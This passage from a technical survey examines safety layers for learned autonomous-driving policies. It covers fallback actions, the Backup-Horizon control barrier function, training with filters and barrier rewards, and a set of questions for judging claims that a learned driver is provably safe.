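Under Wang and Althoff's emergency rule, the vehicle brakes fully if the gap ahead is shorter than the safe distance. Otherwise, it accelerates fully, on the assumption that the car behind caused the problem. They chose this rule because it is easy to reproduce, but they do not prove that it is safe. The vehicle would also accelerate if the gap ahead were safe and the safety layer had failed to find a steering plan.

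Full braking is a suitable fallback when following another car because it always satisfies the stopping-distance barrier while the vehicle is in the safe set. However, it can cause a crash if another car is close behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 10 m apart, and the driver behind takes a second to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to 6 m before the driver reacts. Even if the driver then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at about 29 km/h. If the ego vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s², the cars stay more than 7 m apart while the driver behind slows to match its speed. Although the driver behind would be to blame for the crash, gentler braking is better whenever there is room ahead.

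At a junction, braking can leave the vehicle in the path of cross traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle is 4.5 m long and travelling at 8 m/s, with its front bumper 2 m inside a 5 m conflict zone. Full braking stops it after 4 m, with most of its length still in the zone. Accelerating at 4 m/s² takes it out of the zone in 0.8 seconds. In their survey of earlier work, Wang and Althoff say that one intersection method has no guarantee because it assumes that braking is always safe.

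For lane changes, the fallback can be a controller, like the adaptive cruise control that backs up the lane-change mask of Krasowski and colleagues. Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek published a provably correct adaptive cruise controller in 2021. It keeps the ego vehicle far enough back to stop in time even if the vehicle ahead brakes fully. Each step ends at a safe distance, so the same argument applies to the next step and the guarantee has no time limit. Unlike a stored two-second plan, the controller can run until a lane change passes the check.

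The controller's proof covers following in a lane. A vehicle halfway across the line has to account for a leader in each lane, which is one reason to verify the whole lane change before starting it. The controller also can't protect the vehicle from cross traffic, or from a car that cuts in too close and immediately brakes.

### Taking the safest available action

The safest-action fallback takes the available action with the best safety score. With a barrier function h, this is the action a that maximizes h(f(s, a)), where f(s, a) is the predicted next state. With a risk estimate, it is the action with the lowest predicted risk.

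*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) applies a safety filter to small drones that can slow down, hold their speed or speed up. If no action satisfies h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(s), the filter picks the one that violates the condition least. This is also the action with the largest barrier value h(f(s, a)), because the right-hand side is the same for every action. With several barriers, the designer has to decide how to compare, say, a metre of missing distance with 1 m/s of excess speed.

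Bouton and colleagues used the fallback at intersections, ranking actions by the probability of crossing without a collision. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for highway merging. When a DQN's action fails the check, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest predicted proximity risk, which is based on the distance to the nearest vehicle. Collisions are too rare in short simulations to evaluate the shield, but close approaches are common.

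The choice of score matters a great deal. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m from a stationary queue, with another car 8 m behind at the same speed. It can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop and will hit the queue whatever it does in its lane. The table shows the situation after half a second, assuming that the car behind holds its speed. The last column assumes that the ego vehicle then brakes fully:

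| Acceleration for 0.5 s (m/s²) | Barrier value h (m) | Distance to nearest vehicle (m) | Impact speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −17.8 | 8.25 | 61 |
| 0 | −15.0 | 8.0 | 56 |
| −4 | −9.8 | 7.5 | 45 |
| −8 | −5.0 | 7.0 | 32 |

Full braking has the best barrier value, though it still ends in a crash at 32 km/h. Accelerating is the worst action on the list, but it has the best distance score because the car behind is nearest and half a second is too short for the queue to affect the score.

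For a stationary obstacle, the impact speed under full braking is √(2b|h|), where b is the maximum deceleration and h is the barrier value. The barrier value therefore also ranks the actions by how severe the crash would be. But the ranking covers only the actions on the list. If these are all longitudinal accelerations, the vehicle will hit the obstacle even when it could have steered into a free lane.

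### Learning which action is least risky

A score that looks further ahead could prevent the car from accelerating towards the queue. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) trained such a score at the self-driving company Nuro, in *CIMRL*. A model trained on human driving proposes a set of trajectories. One network estimates each trajectory's future reward, Q_task, and another estimates its future risk, Q_risk. A state is in the "safe zone" if at least one trajectory has a risk at or below a set threshold.

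Inside the safe zone, the system masks trajectories above the risk threshold. If every trajectory exceeds it, a separate recovery policy, trained to favour trajectories with low Q_risk, takes over. Booher and colleagues explain that the system samples from this policy's probabilities, so it may not pick the least risky trajectory.

They tested the system in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic:

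| Method | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, most likely trajectory | 41.3% | 14.2% |
| Soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| CIMRL | 16.8% | 21.7% |

CIMRL had far fewer collisions than the imitation model but only slightly fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning. The CIMRL paper attributes the high violation rates to the trajectory generator, whose errors add up as the vehicle drifts from its course.

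In Nuro's own test, on 30,000 scenes selected for difficulty, the vehicle collided 82% as often with CIMRL as with the imitation policy and got stuck 55% as often. Adding backup plans from a conventional planner reduced the stuck rate to 17% of the imitation policy's, but the collision rate rose to 88%. The other vehicles didn't react to the ego vehicle, so some collisions may have been unavoidable. Nuro also ran the trained policies on public roads, but Booher and colleagues give no collision rate for those drives.

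None of these tests removes the recovery policy, so they don't show how much it contributes. Booher and colleagues refer to safety guarantees, but the safe zone depends on a learned estimate that has no proof behind it. The estimate is likely to be least reliable in rare situations, where the recovery policy is most needed.

### Keeping a safe action available

A layer can instead prevent the problem by approving only actions that leave the vehicle a safe way to continue. Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that such a shield should never run out of safe actions. Zoon's shield predicts a next state no safer than the real one could be. It approves the action only if a safe trajectory exists from that state even in the worst case, so the first action of that trajectory is available at the next step.

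Zoon tested the shield in the driving simulator CARLA, on a straight road with traffic, with 11 pedal positions available to the vehicle. The vehicle had no collisions during or after training. Each run began with enough room to stop, because the argument holds only if the vehicle has a safe action at the start.

The argument shows that a safe action exists, but the layer still has to find it. Squires and colleagues solve this by building their barriers on an escape manoeuvre that specifies the safe action in advance, though only for simple traffic with no cars behind.

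Many barrier filters don't check far enough ahead to keep a safe action available. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, decides ten times a second and can brake at 6 m/s². Its filter lets the gap shrink by at most 20% per step. At 5 m, the car may still cover 1 m in the next step without braking. But at 4 m, it may cover only 0.8 m, and even after a step of full braking it covers 0.94 m, so the filter's optimization program has no solution. A crash was already certain at 5 m because the car needs more than 8 m to stop.

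### The Backup-Horizon CBF step by step

Xu and colleagues developed a barrier function that looks ahead until every vehicle has stopped. Their Backup-Horizon CBF is for connected vehicles that each follow a known route. For a proposed control, the calculation works as follows:

1. Predict where the vehicles will be if they apply the control now and then brake fully to a standstill, steering towards the centre of their lanes.
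2. At each future time step, compute the margin for every safety constraint. For two vehicles, this is the distance between their rectangular outlines minus 10 cm. For a lane edge, it is a lower bound on the distance minus 2 cm.
3. Take the smallest margin along the way. This is the backup value B.
4. Accept the control only if B(next) ≥ (1 − λ)B(now) for every constraint, where λ is above 0 and at most 1.

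If B starts non-negative, the last condition keeps it non-negative. As with γ in cruise control, a smaller λ makes the filter intervene earlier. At 50 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s² and ten decisions a second, the prediction covers 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds. In the example above, B is about −3 m at a gap of 5 m, so the filter would have made the car brake earlier.

If B is non-negative for every constraint, a safe control exists. Suppose all vehicles now start braking fully. They then follow the path that the filter has already predicted. The smallest margin over the rest of that path can't be lower than the smallest margin over the whole path, so B doesn't fall. Full braking therefore satisfies every condition at once. B is still non-negative in the next state, so the same argument applies at every later step, which makes the filter recursively feasible even with limited brakes and steering.

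The closest safe control is hard to find because the margins depend on the controls in a complicated way, so the filter solves a simplified quadratic program and checks the result against the exact conditions. If the result fails, the filter corrects the program and tries again, up to three times. If no attempt succeeds, the vehicle brakes along its route. The proof covers this fallback, whereas an ordinary emergency stop can leave a car in the middle of a junction.

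### Dividing the margin between two vehicles

The distance between two vehicles depends on what both do, but each has to choose its control without knowing the other's choice. Xu and colleagues have every vehicle broadcast its state and route at each step, so both vehicles can calculate both braking paths and how much the gap between them may shrink at each predicted step. They divide this allowance into two shares.

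The vehicle approaching the other gets the larger share of the allowed reduction in the gap, since it is more likely to need it. For example, if one car follows another with 20 m between their centres and the gap may shrink by 1 m, the rear car may use 84 cm of that and the front car 16 cm. The proof holds for any shares that add up to one.

Both cars must measure their shares of the reduction in the distance between them along the same fixed direction. An earlier method compares each car's planned movement with the other's braking path and allows each car half of the reduction. This can fail when both cars leave their braking paths at once, because their combined effect on the distance can exceed the sum of their separate effects. In the tests, a version with this split lost the guarantee in 4 of 60 runs, although no vehicles collided.

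### Comparison with other filters

Xu and colleagues tested the filters on ten policies that they had deliberately taken from early in training, when they still crashed often. Sixteen vehicles drove on the map of a real roundabout and twelve on that of an intersection. Each filter had 60 runs of one simulated minute:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 steps |
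|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | – |
| One-step condition with the same margins | 0.61 | 60 | – |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 | – |
| Backup filter with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

All the filters that looked ahead along a braking path avoided collisions. All the one-step filters had collisions, each following a step in which the program had no solution. More precise vehicle outlines did not account for the difference, since the one-step filter with the same margins still had collisions, while a Backup-Horizon version with rounded outlines had none.

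Model predictive shielding, a form of action replacement, provides the same guarantee by braking fully whenever the policy's action fails the check. In tests with ten decisions a second, each vehicle switched to full braking about once every 1.5 seconds with shielding, compared with once every 30 seconds with the new, more elaborate filter. The filter barely increased the number of vehicles reaching their destinations, from 1.18 to 1.20 per second.

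Each vehicle needed about 13 milliseconds per step, well within the 100-millisecond limit. A central computer that solved one problem for all vehicles was no safer, and it exceeded that limit with 20 or more vehicles.

### Replacing 1,264 human drivers

The final test used recordings of 1,264 cars and vans at a roundabout in Aachen, covering 115 km of driving. Xu and colleagues replaced every driver, rather than just one, with a filtered policy that started in the recorded state and followed the same route. The policies had already been trained with the filter.

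No vehicle collided or touched a lane edge, and all reached their goals. Median travel time fell by 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Only 2.0% of the vehicles stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers. The ride was much less comfortable, with about four times as much jerk.

The time saving isn't a fair measure of driving skill, because the filter has no rule about right of way. About 90% of the time saved came before the vehicles merged. Human drivers entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies did so half the time when it was 1.4 seconds away. In one case, a policy entered so close ahead of a circulating vehicle that that vehicle had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s.

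The guarantee also depends on strict assumptions. The vehicles must move exactly as the model predicts and start in a state with a non-negative backup value. Any vehicle that appears later must also leave every backup value non-negative. The proof covers only the moments when the filter makes a decision, and at 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 m between decisions. Messages must arrive reliably and without delay. If a message is 0.1 seconds late, the sender may be 1.4 m from its reported position, far more than the 10 cm clearance covers.

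Most importantly, every vehicle has to cooperate, because the filter relies on each one braking along its route when necessary. The recordings contained no pedestrians or cyclists. At a junction, the filter may let the ego vehicle cross because an approaching car could still stop. If a human driver accelerates instead, the proof no longer applies. Xu and colleagues leave traffic with human drivers to future work. A filter for such traffic would have to allow for everything those drivers could legally do. The worst-case intersection check did this, but with it the ego vehicle reached its goal in fewer than a third of the recorded scenarios.

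## Training a policy together with its safety layer

Because a safety layer's proof doesn't depend on the policy, a designer can add the layer after training or use it from the start. Some researchers train with the layer and then remove it to save computing time, but this loses the safety guarantee. These choices affect what the policy learns, because a layer that changes an action also changes the reward and the next state.

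### Four ways to record a corrected action

After every step, a learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the safety layer intervened, the algorithm could store either the action the policy proposed or the one the vehicle carried out.

Suppose the ego vehicle is using Wang's highway filter. It is travelling at 30 m/s behind a slower car, and its stopping-distance barrier h has fallen to 5 m. With γ = 3 per second and a braking limit of 8 m/s², the filter permits at most 8 × (3 × 5/30 − 1) = −4 m/s². The policy proposes +2 m/s², and the filter changes this to −4. In the next 0.04 seconds, the vehicle gets 1.2 m closer to its goal, for which Wang's reward function gives 6 points. Wang's optional penalty for corrections subtracts 50 points times the change in acceleration divided by the maximum acceleration, here 50 × 6/8 = 37.5. (Changes to the steering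 have a similar penalty.)

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such a step:

| What the learner records | Action (m/s²) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +2 | 6 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | +2 | −31.5 |
| Executed action | −4 | 6 |
| Both, as separate records | +2 and −4 | −31.5 and 6 |

Recording the policy's proposed action treats the filter as part of the environment. In this record, a proposed acceleration of +2 m/s² slows the car and earns 6 points, which is true as long as the filter stays on.

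Recording the executed action describes the vehicle's motion correctly but works poorly with PPO, which learns from its own policy's choices and limits how much their probabilities can change in one update. Suppose the policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The executed action is then six standard deviations from the mean. Moving the mean just 0.1 m/s² towards it raises its probability density by 81%, compared with PPO's usual limit of about 20%. For an action one standard deviation away, the same move raises the density by only 10%.

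Off-policy algorithms such as DQN and DDPG can learn from actions that their current policy didn't choose. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) therefore allows these algorithms to record either the action the policy proposed or the one executed after the safety layer, but requires the proposed action for PPO. If an off-policy algorithm records only executed actions, it gets no data on the unsafe proposals, so nothing corrects its estimate if it overvalues them.

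### When different proposals have the same result

In the example, the safety layer would have changed proposals of −3, 0 and +3 m/s² to −4, and each would have earned 6 points. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. With Wang's penalty, the three rewards differ (−0.25, −19 and −37.75), so the policy can learn to propose actions closer to the safe range.

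Aliasing affects learning more directly if the designer makes the filter the policy's last layer and differentiates through it. The filter outputs the lower of the proposal and −4, so its output is constant for all proposals above −4. The derivative there is zero, and no learning signal passes through. If the filter is part of the environment instead, the learner relies on a critic, a neural network that estimates the value of each proposal. The true values are also constant above −4, but the network's smooth approximation often has a slight slope there.

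Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the optimal value functions are the same whether the filter is part of the policy or part of the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this arrangement could match or beat the other. Aliasing can also stop learning altogether when the filter is part of the environment, as it sometimes did in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) on CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. A penalty that grew with the square of the correction restored the learning signal.

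Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also got their best results by penalising the squared size of the correction. A constant penalty for every intervention shows that a proposal was unsafe, but not by how much. In theory, a policy that maximises the penalised reward never proposes an action that the filter has to change, but in practice its behaviour depends on the weight of the penalty, and nothing guarantees that its proposals are always safe. In the example, the penalty for one correction equals the reward for six steps of progress, so a large weight can also make the policy too cautious.

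### What happens when the layer is removed

Wang tested each trained policy again with the filter switched off:

| Training | highD: collisions | highD: left the road | highD: reached the goal | SUMO: collisions | SUMO: left the road | SUMO: reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.4% | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.0% |
| Filter | 29.27% | 18.85% | 47.7% | 4.49% | 34.16% | 35.3% |
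| Filter and penalty | 4.33% | 0.34% | 90.0% | 0.77% | 0.07% | 81.8% |

The policy trained with the filter but no penalty collided in 29.3% of the highD tests, nearly ten times as often as the one trained without protection. In SUMO, it left the road in about a third of runs. It had apparently relied on the filter even to stay on the road, which supports the earlier explanation for its poor progress in SUMO.

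In their 2020 study of lane changes, Krasowski and colleagues found the same problem with action masking. When tested without the mask, policies trained with it collided in 23% (LSTM) and 27% (MLP) of scenarios, compared with about 1% for policies trained without it. Their explanation is that the protected policies never experienced dangerous situations or the large penalties that go with them.

Wang's reward function subtracts 1,000 points for a collision, but this penalty never applies if the filter prevents every collision. The filter also keeps the vehicle away from near-crash states. Without the filter, one bad action can take the vehicle into a situation the policy was not trained for.

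A mask removes the training signal for the actions it blocks. In the earlier example of a fast car approaching on the left, the policy gave the unsafe lane change a probability of 0.50 before masking. The mask sets this to zero whatever the network outputs for that action. Changing that output slightly has no effect on the masked probabilities, so its gradient is zero, and training in this state can't make the lane change less likely. Training in other states may, because they share the same network. If it doesn't, the vehicle will pull out in front of the fast car half the time once the mask is removed.

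Wang's penalty supplies much of the missing signal, since it penalises the learner each time the filter corrects an unsafe action. It reduced the collision rate without the filter to 4.3% on highD and 0.8% in SUMO. These rates are close to, but not clearly better than, those of the unprotected policy, which learned from crashes in simulation.

A penalty doesn't always work this well. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested policies on a version of the computer game Snake. Once the shield was removed, policies trained without it did best, outperforming even those that had lost 100 points for every blocked action. The paper's tentative explanation is that the penalty discouraged actions that could lead to a crash later, rather than those that caused one immediately. The penalty was also the same for every blocked action, whereas Wang's grows with the size of the correction.

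Another remedy is to phase out the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the policy gradually experiences the consequences of its mistakes. The method is meant for cases where the shield is too strict and entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous, which limits its use for driving to simulation.

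### Adding the layer after training

Krasowski and colleagues also added the mask to policies that had trained without it in 2020. These policies caused no collisions and reached 87% of their goals. The LSTM trained with the mask did equally well, but the MLP trained with it reached only 75% of its goals.

This result helps explain why policies reach fewer goals with the mask. Before the researchers added it, the policies had reached 95% (LSTM) and 97% (MLP) of their goals. The LSTM's drop to 87% therefore seems to come entirely from the mask's restrictions during the test. Of the MLP's 22-point drop, about 10 points come from these restrictions and the other 12 from training with the mask.

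It can therefore make sense to train the policy in simulation without the layer and add the layer before the vehicle goes on the road, particularly since training with this mask took 16 times as much computing time. But if the policy is trained on a real vehicle, the layer has to prevent crashes from the start.

The finding may not extend to filters that correct steering and acceleration many times a second. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a small Crazyflie drone followed its path poorly when they added a filter to a PPO policy trained without one. A policy trained with the filter and a penalty flew more smoothly and accurately. They warn of chattering, in which the policy repeatedly moves toward a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it. In a car, passengers would feel this as repeated sharp braking. Highway lane changes were probably an easier test, because the vehicle seldom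 needed to change lanes.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend starting each training run in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter doesn't lower final performance if the filter is permissive enough. In simulated tests, the filtered policies did at least as well as unconstrained ones, while a method that only limited the expected cost did much worse on one of the tasks. The condition matters in driving because the worst-case intersection check rejects many crossings that would have been safe, and the policy can't learn to make them while the check stays in place.

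### Masking, projection and replacement compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of intervention on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms: DQN, two versions of PPO, and two off-policy methods for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. They trained each algorithm ten times with different random seeds. All three interventions used the same set of safe states. In the main comparison, replacement chose a safe action at random.

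None of the protected systems left the safe set, whereas the unprotected ones still did at the end of training. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average over the five algorithms and intervened much less often than projection. Projection moves an unsafe action only as far as the edge of the permitted range, so after several corrections the system may have few safe actions left.

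The way of recording corrected actions also mattered:

- Recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best for both projection and replacement. It even beat the average of the unprotected algorithms.
- Recording the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, particularly with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the policy would have been less likely to choose it.

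They recommend penalties where possible, and advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build on.

The ranking may not carry over to driving. The pendulum and the quadrotor had no moving obstacles to avoid, and the quadrotor's reward depended mainly on how close it stayed to its target state. Random replacement could do well in such tests, but a car that picked a random safe acceleration at every correction would be very uncomfortable to ride in.

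The benchmark also used a restrictive form of continuous masking, in which the safe range must have the same centre as the full range. In the earlier masking example, the car could accelerate at −8 to +3 m/s², and values up to 0.75 were safe. The largest safe range with the same centre runs from −5.75 to 0.75, which rules out the hardest braking.

The little evidence from driving doesn't show the same ranking. On highD, the vehicle reached 93.2% of its goals with Wang's projection filter and 85.7% with the 2020 masking method, and neither method caused a collision. This comparison is also flawed, because the masked policy had only a few manoeuvres to choose from.

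### Rewards built from barrier values

A barrier function can also guide training through the reward, without changing any actions. *Beyond Safety Filtering*, published in May 2026, describes such a reward for connected vehicles at a four-way intersection. The reward calculation inserts the policy's actions into the barrier condition and finds ψ, the amount by which they satisfy it, without solving a quadratic program. The penalty is zero unless ψ is negative, in which case it grows in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum of 1. The overall penalty is the mean of three values, one for each road edge and an average for the other vehicles.

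The usual alternatives penalise short distances or a short time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide at their present velocities. These measures depend on the vehicle's state. The barrier reward also depends on the action, so the learner gets immediate feedback on whether braking was better than accelerating.

The test gave one point for each vehicle that got through the intersection, took one away for each collision, and subtracted a little for uncomfortable driving:

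| Safety reward | Average score over all settings | Standard deviation | Best score | Filter activation at best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier values | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column measures how much a barrier filter would have corrected each policy. With the best settings, the barrier and time-to-collision rewards differed by about 10% on this measure. The barrier reward's lead is far larger in the averages, but much of that gap comes from poor settings of the time-to-collision reward, and the averages also depend on which values the researchers tried. The barrier reward had one safety parameter to tune, while the others had two, and its clearest advantage is that it needs less tuning. The simulated vehicles were small models with a top speed of 1 m/s.

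### Rewarding actions that leave room to brake

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues built a reward from their Backup-Horizon CBF, which covers the time until every vehicle has stopped. The reward subtracts up to one point for each road edge and up to one for the other vehicles, depending on the worst violation. If the vehicle is in a state where braking can't save it, the penalty continues but shrinks as the vehicle's actions improve the margin.

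They trained ten policies with each of three rewards, half on a roundabout map and half on an intersection map. The table gives collisions per kilometre without any filter:

| Safety reward | Map used in training | Other map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier condition | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The one-step reward was barely better than time to collision on the familiar map and worse on the new one. Both barrier rewards used the same safety margins, so the Backup-Horizon reward did better because it looked further ahead. Policies with this reward drove more slowly during training, at 38–40% of the speed limit instead of 47–51%, but in tests on the familiar map, about as many vehicles reached their destinations as with the other rewards.

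All the policies still collided on the unfamiliar map, so even this reward can't replace a filter.

### Training with both a filter and a barrier reward

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine the two methods so that a robot can later operate without a filter. During training, a barrier filter corrects each proposed velocity v. There is only one constraint, ∇h·v ≥ −γh, so the program can use a formula instead of solving a quadratic program. If v violates the constraint, the corrected velocity is

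v + (−γh − ∇h·v)·∇h/‖∇h‖².

The formula adds the smallest change that satisfies the constraint. Yang and colleagues prove that applying it at fixed intervals weakens the bound on h by an amount that approaches zero as the intervals get shorter.

The reward has two safety terms. The first subtracts the amount by which the proposal violates the barrier condition. The second is exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1, which is zero when the filter makes no change and approaches −1 for large corrections. The second term is almost flat when the correction is much larger than σ, so it gives the learner little guidance there, but the penalty from the first term keeps growing with the violation.

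They tested the combination on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows the success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | With a filter in the test | Without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

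As in Wang's tests, a policy trained with only a filter performed worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since adding the filter during training raised the success rate in tests without a filter by less than one percentage point. The gain was about four points (91.7% against 87.6%) when the robot's motion was randomly disturbed. The filter mainly helped by preventing safety violations during training and speeding up learning.

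Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, which then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs up to 30 cm high without a filter. This is an impressive result on real hardware, but it isn't evidence that a car can drive safely without a filter. Even in the simple navigation task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

### Fine-tuning on a new road without crashing

Xu and colleagues used their filter to improve policies that still crashed often. They fine-tuned ten such policies, each on both maps, which gave 20 training runs for each method. The vehicles carried out the filtered actions, while the learner recorded the proposed ones. A penalty grew with how much the filter changed the vehicle's next speed and steering angle. Every so often, they also tested the policies without a filter:

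| Method of fine-tuning | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| Best one-step filter | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Backup filter with a fixed horizon | 0 | 0.07 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0.04 |

Before fine-tuning, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre without a filter. The Backup-Horizon filter with its penalty reduced this rate by 95%, mostly within the first 40 of 100 training rounds. The Backup-Horizon reward without a filter worked about as well in the end, but the vehicles had 0.96 collisions per kilometre during training, which is acceptable in simulation but not on a road.

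The policies ended up just as safe with model predictive shielding, which brakes fully at every intervention, so the type of intervention seems to have mattered less here than in the quadrotor benchmark. The fixed-horizon filter also avoided collisions during training, but it lost its guarantee in 19 of the 20 runs.

The policies fine-tuned with the Backup-Horizon filter became safer without standing still. When they drove without a filter, the number of vehicles that reached their destinations rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second. They still had about one collision for every 25 km, which is far too many for driving without a filter. With the filter on, it changed 6.1% of actions, down from 13.7% before fine-tuning, and switches to full braking fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 steps.

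## Judging a claim that a learned driver is safe

A paper may call a safety layer provably safe even though its proof covers only a single time step or assumes that every car on the road runs the same software. A test without collisions may have lasted only a few hours. To judge such a claim, a reader has to compare the proof's assumptions with conditions on real roads and check how much driving the tests covered.

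### Six questions about a guarantee

1. What does the layer guarantee? It may rule out every collision, rule out only those that the ego vehicle causes (legal safety), or merely keep the probability of a collision below a limit.
2. How long does the guarantee last? It may cover one time step, the planning horizon or all later time. A guarantee without a time limit requires recursive feasibility.
3. How may other road users behave? They may have to obey traffic rules, follow a statistical model or cooperate.
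4. What can the vehicle in the proof do? Its braking, grip and response time should be no better than the real vehicle's.
5. What does the layer have to measure, and how accurately?
6. What happens when the check fails? The response should be part of the proof.

If a paper leaves one of these questions unanswered, its proof usually assumes the ideal case, such as perfect sensors or instant brakes.

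Wang and Althoff sorted 29 earlier learning methods for driving by the safety guarantee they offer. Only four guaranteed safety without a time limit, and all four were masks for discrete actions. Eleven had a weaker guarantee, such as safety for one time step or with a certain probability. The other 14 had no guarantee, or none for some manoeuvres.

The table applies the questions to the main layers described so far. "Legal motion" means any motion that traffic rules and the assumed physical limits allow.

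| Layer | Guarantee and duration | Other road users | Vehicle and sensing | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' cruise filter | Minimum distance with a set probability, per step | Follow a model corrected with data | Accelerations of up to 100 m/s² | Smallest possible violation |
| Fulton and Platzer's cruise control | Safe as long as the model monitor passes | Follow the model's equations | Follows the model's equations | Lifts the mask if the model is wrong |
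| Wang's highway filter | Legal safety, without proof that a solution always exists | Leader stays in lane and brakes no harder than the ego vehicle | No delay or sensor error | Relaxes the constraints |
| Krasowski and colleagues' lane-change mask | Legal safety, no time limit | Any legal motion | Brakes at 11.5 m/s² after 0.32 s | Verified cruise controller |
| Wang and Althoff's reachability layer | Legal safety, no time limit | Any legal motion | Up to 11.5 m/s²; errors of up to 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s | Last plan, then an unproven emergency rule |
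| Krasowski and colleagues' intersection mask | Legal safety, no time limit | Any legal motion, even if they should yield | Brakes and accelerates at 8 m/s²; exact positions and speeds | Last verified ending |
| Bouton and colleagues' risk mask | At most 0.01% risk per decision, if the safest actions follow | Follow a probabilistic model | Exact positions, rounded to 2 m | Safest available action |
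| Kamran and colleagues' intersection check | No collision while stopping or leaving the junction | Accelerate fully up to a top speed | Errors of up to three standard deviations | Emergency manoeuvre |
| Xu and colleagues' Backup-Horizon CBF | No collision at decision times, no time limit | All cooperate and share their routes | Brakes at 6 m/s²; exact positions, no delay | Brakes along its route, as the proof allows |

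A long-lasting safety guarantee can depend on optimistic assumptions about the vehicle. The two highway safety layers whose guarantees have no time limit both assume the car can brake at 11.5 m/s², so a designer would have to recalculate every safe distance before using them on an ordinary road.

### When the measurements are wrong

In the earlier cruise-control example, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s, 50 m behind a leader at 25 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and γ is 1 per second. The filter calculates h = 32.8 m and permits an acceleration of 0.75 m/s². If the leader is 1 m closer and 1 m/s slower than measured, h is 28.8 m, and the ego vehicle should be braking at 0.3 m/s².

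If the designer knows the largest possible error, the filter can calculate h with the least favourable values. Wang and Althoff do this with reachable sets, starting from every state within 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s of the measured one. For a fixed sequence of controls, the uncertainty in position then grows to 0.3 m over the two-second plan.

Such a small allowance has little effect, but real sensors may need a larger one. Kamran and colleagues trained their policies with standard deviations of 1 m and 2 m/s, which they scaled with distance, and allowed for three standard deviations. An allowance of 3 m and 6 m/s would reduce h in the example by 19.5 m. The ego vehicle would then have to brake at about 4.5 m/s², even if the leader was exactly where the sensors placed it.

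Sensor noise also made the safety layer intervene more. The intervention cost of the most comfortable policy rose from 10.0 with perfect sensors to 25.5 with error standard deviations of 2 m and 4 m/s. The simulation cut off all errors at three standard deviations, but a normally distributed error exceeds that limit about once in 370 measurements. With a measurement every 0.3 seconds, that is about once every two minutes for each measured quantity.

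A probabilistic CBF replaces the fixed limit with a chosen probability. Udatha, Lyu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging*, treat the uncertainty in each vehicle's motion as a normally distributed error. The barrier condition then has to hold with probability η, which requires

expected value of (dh/dt + γh) ≥ Φ⁻¹(η)·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of dh/dt. Φ⁻¹(η) is the number of standard deviations needed, about 1.6 for 95%, 2.3 for 99% and 4.8 for all but one case in a million. If σ is 1 m/s in the cruise-control example, these levels lower the permitted acceleration from 0.75 to 0.31, 0.13 and −0.5 m/s².

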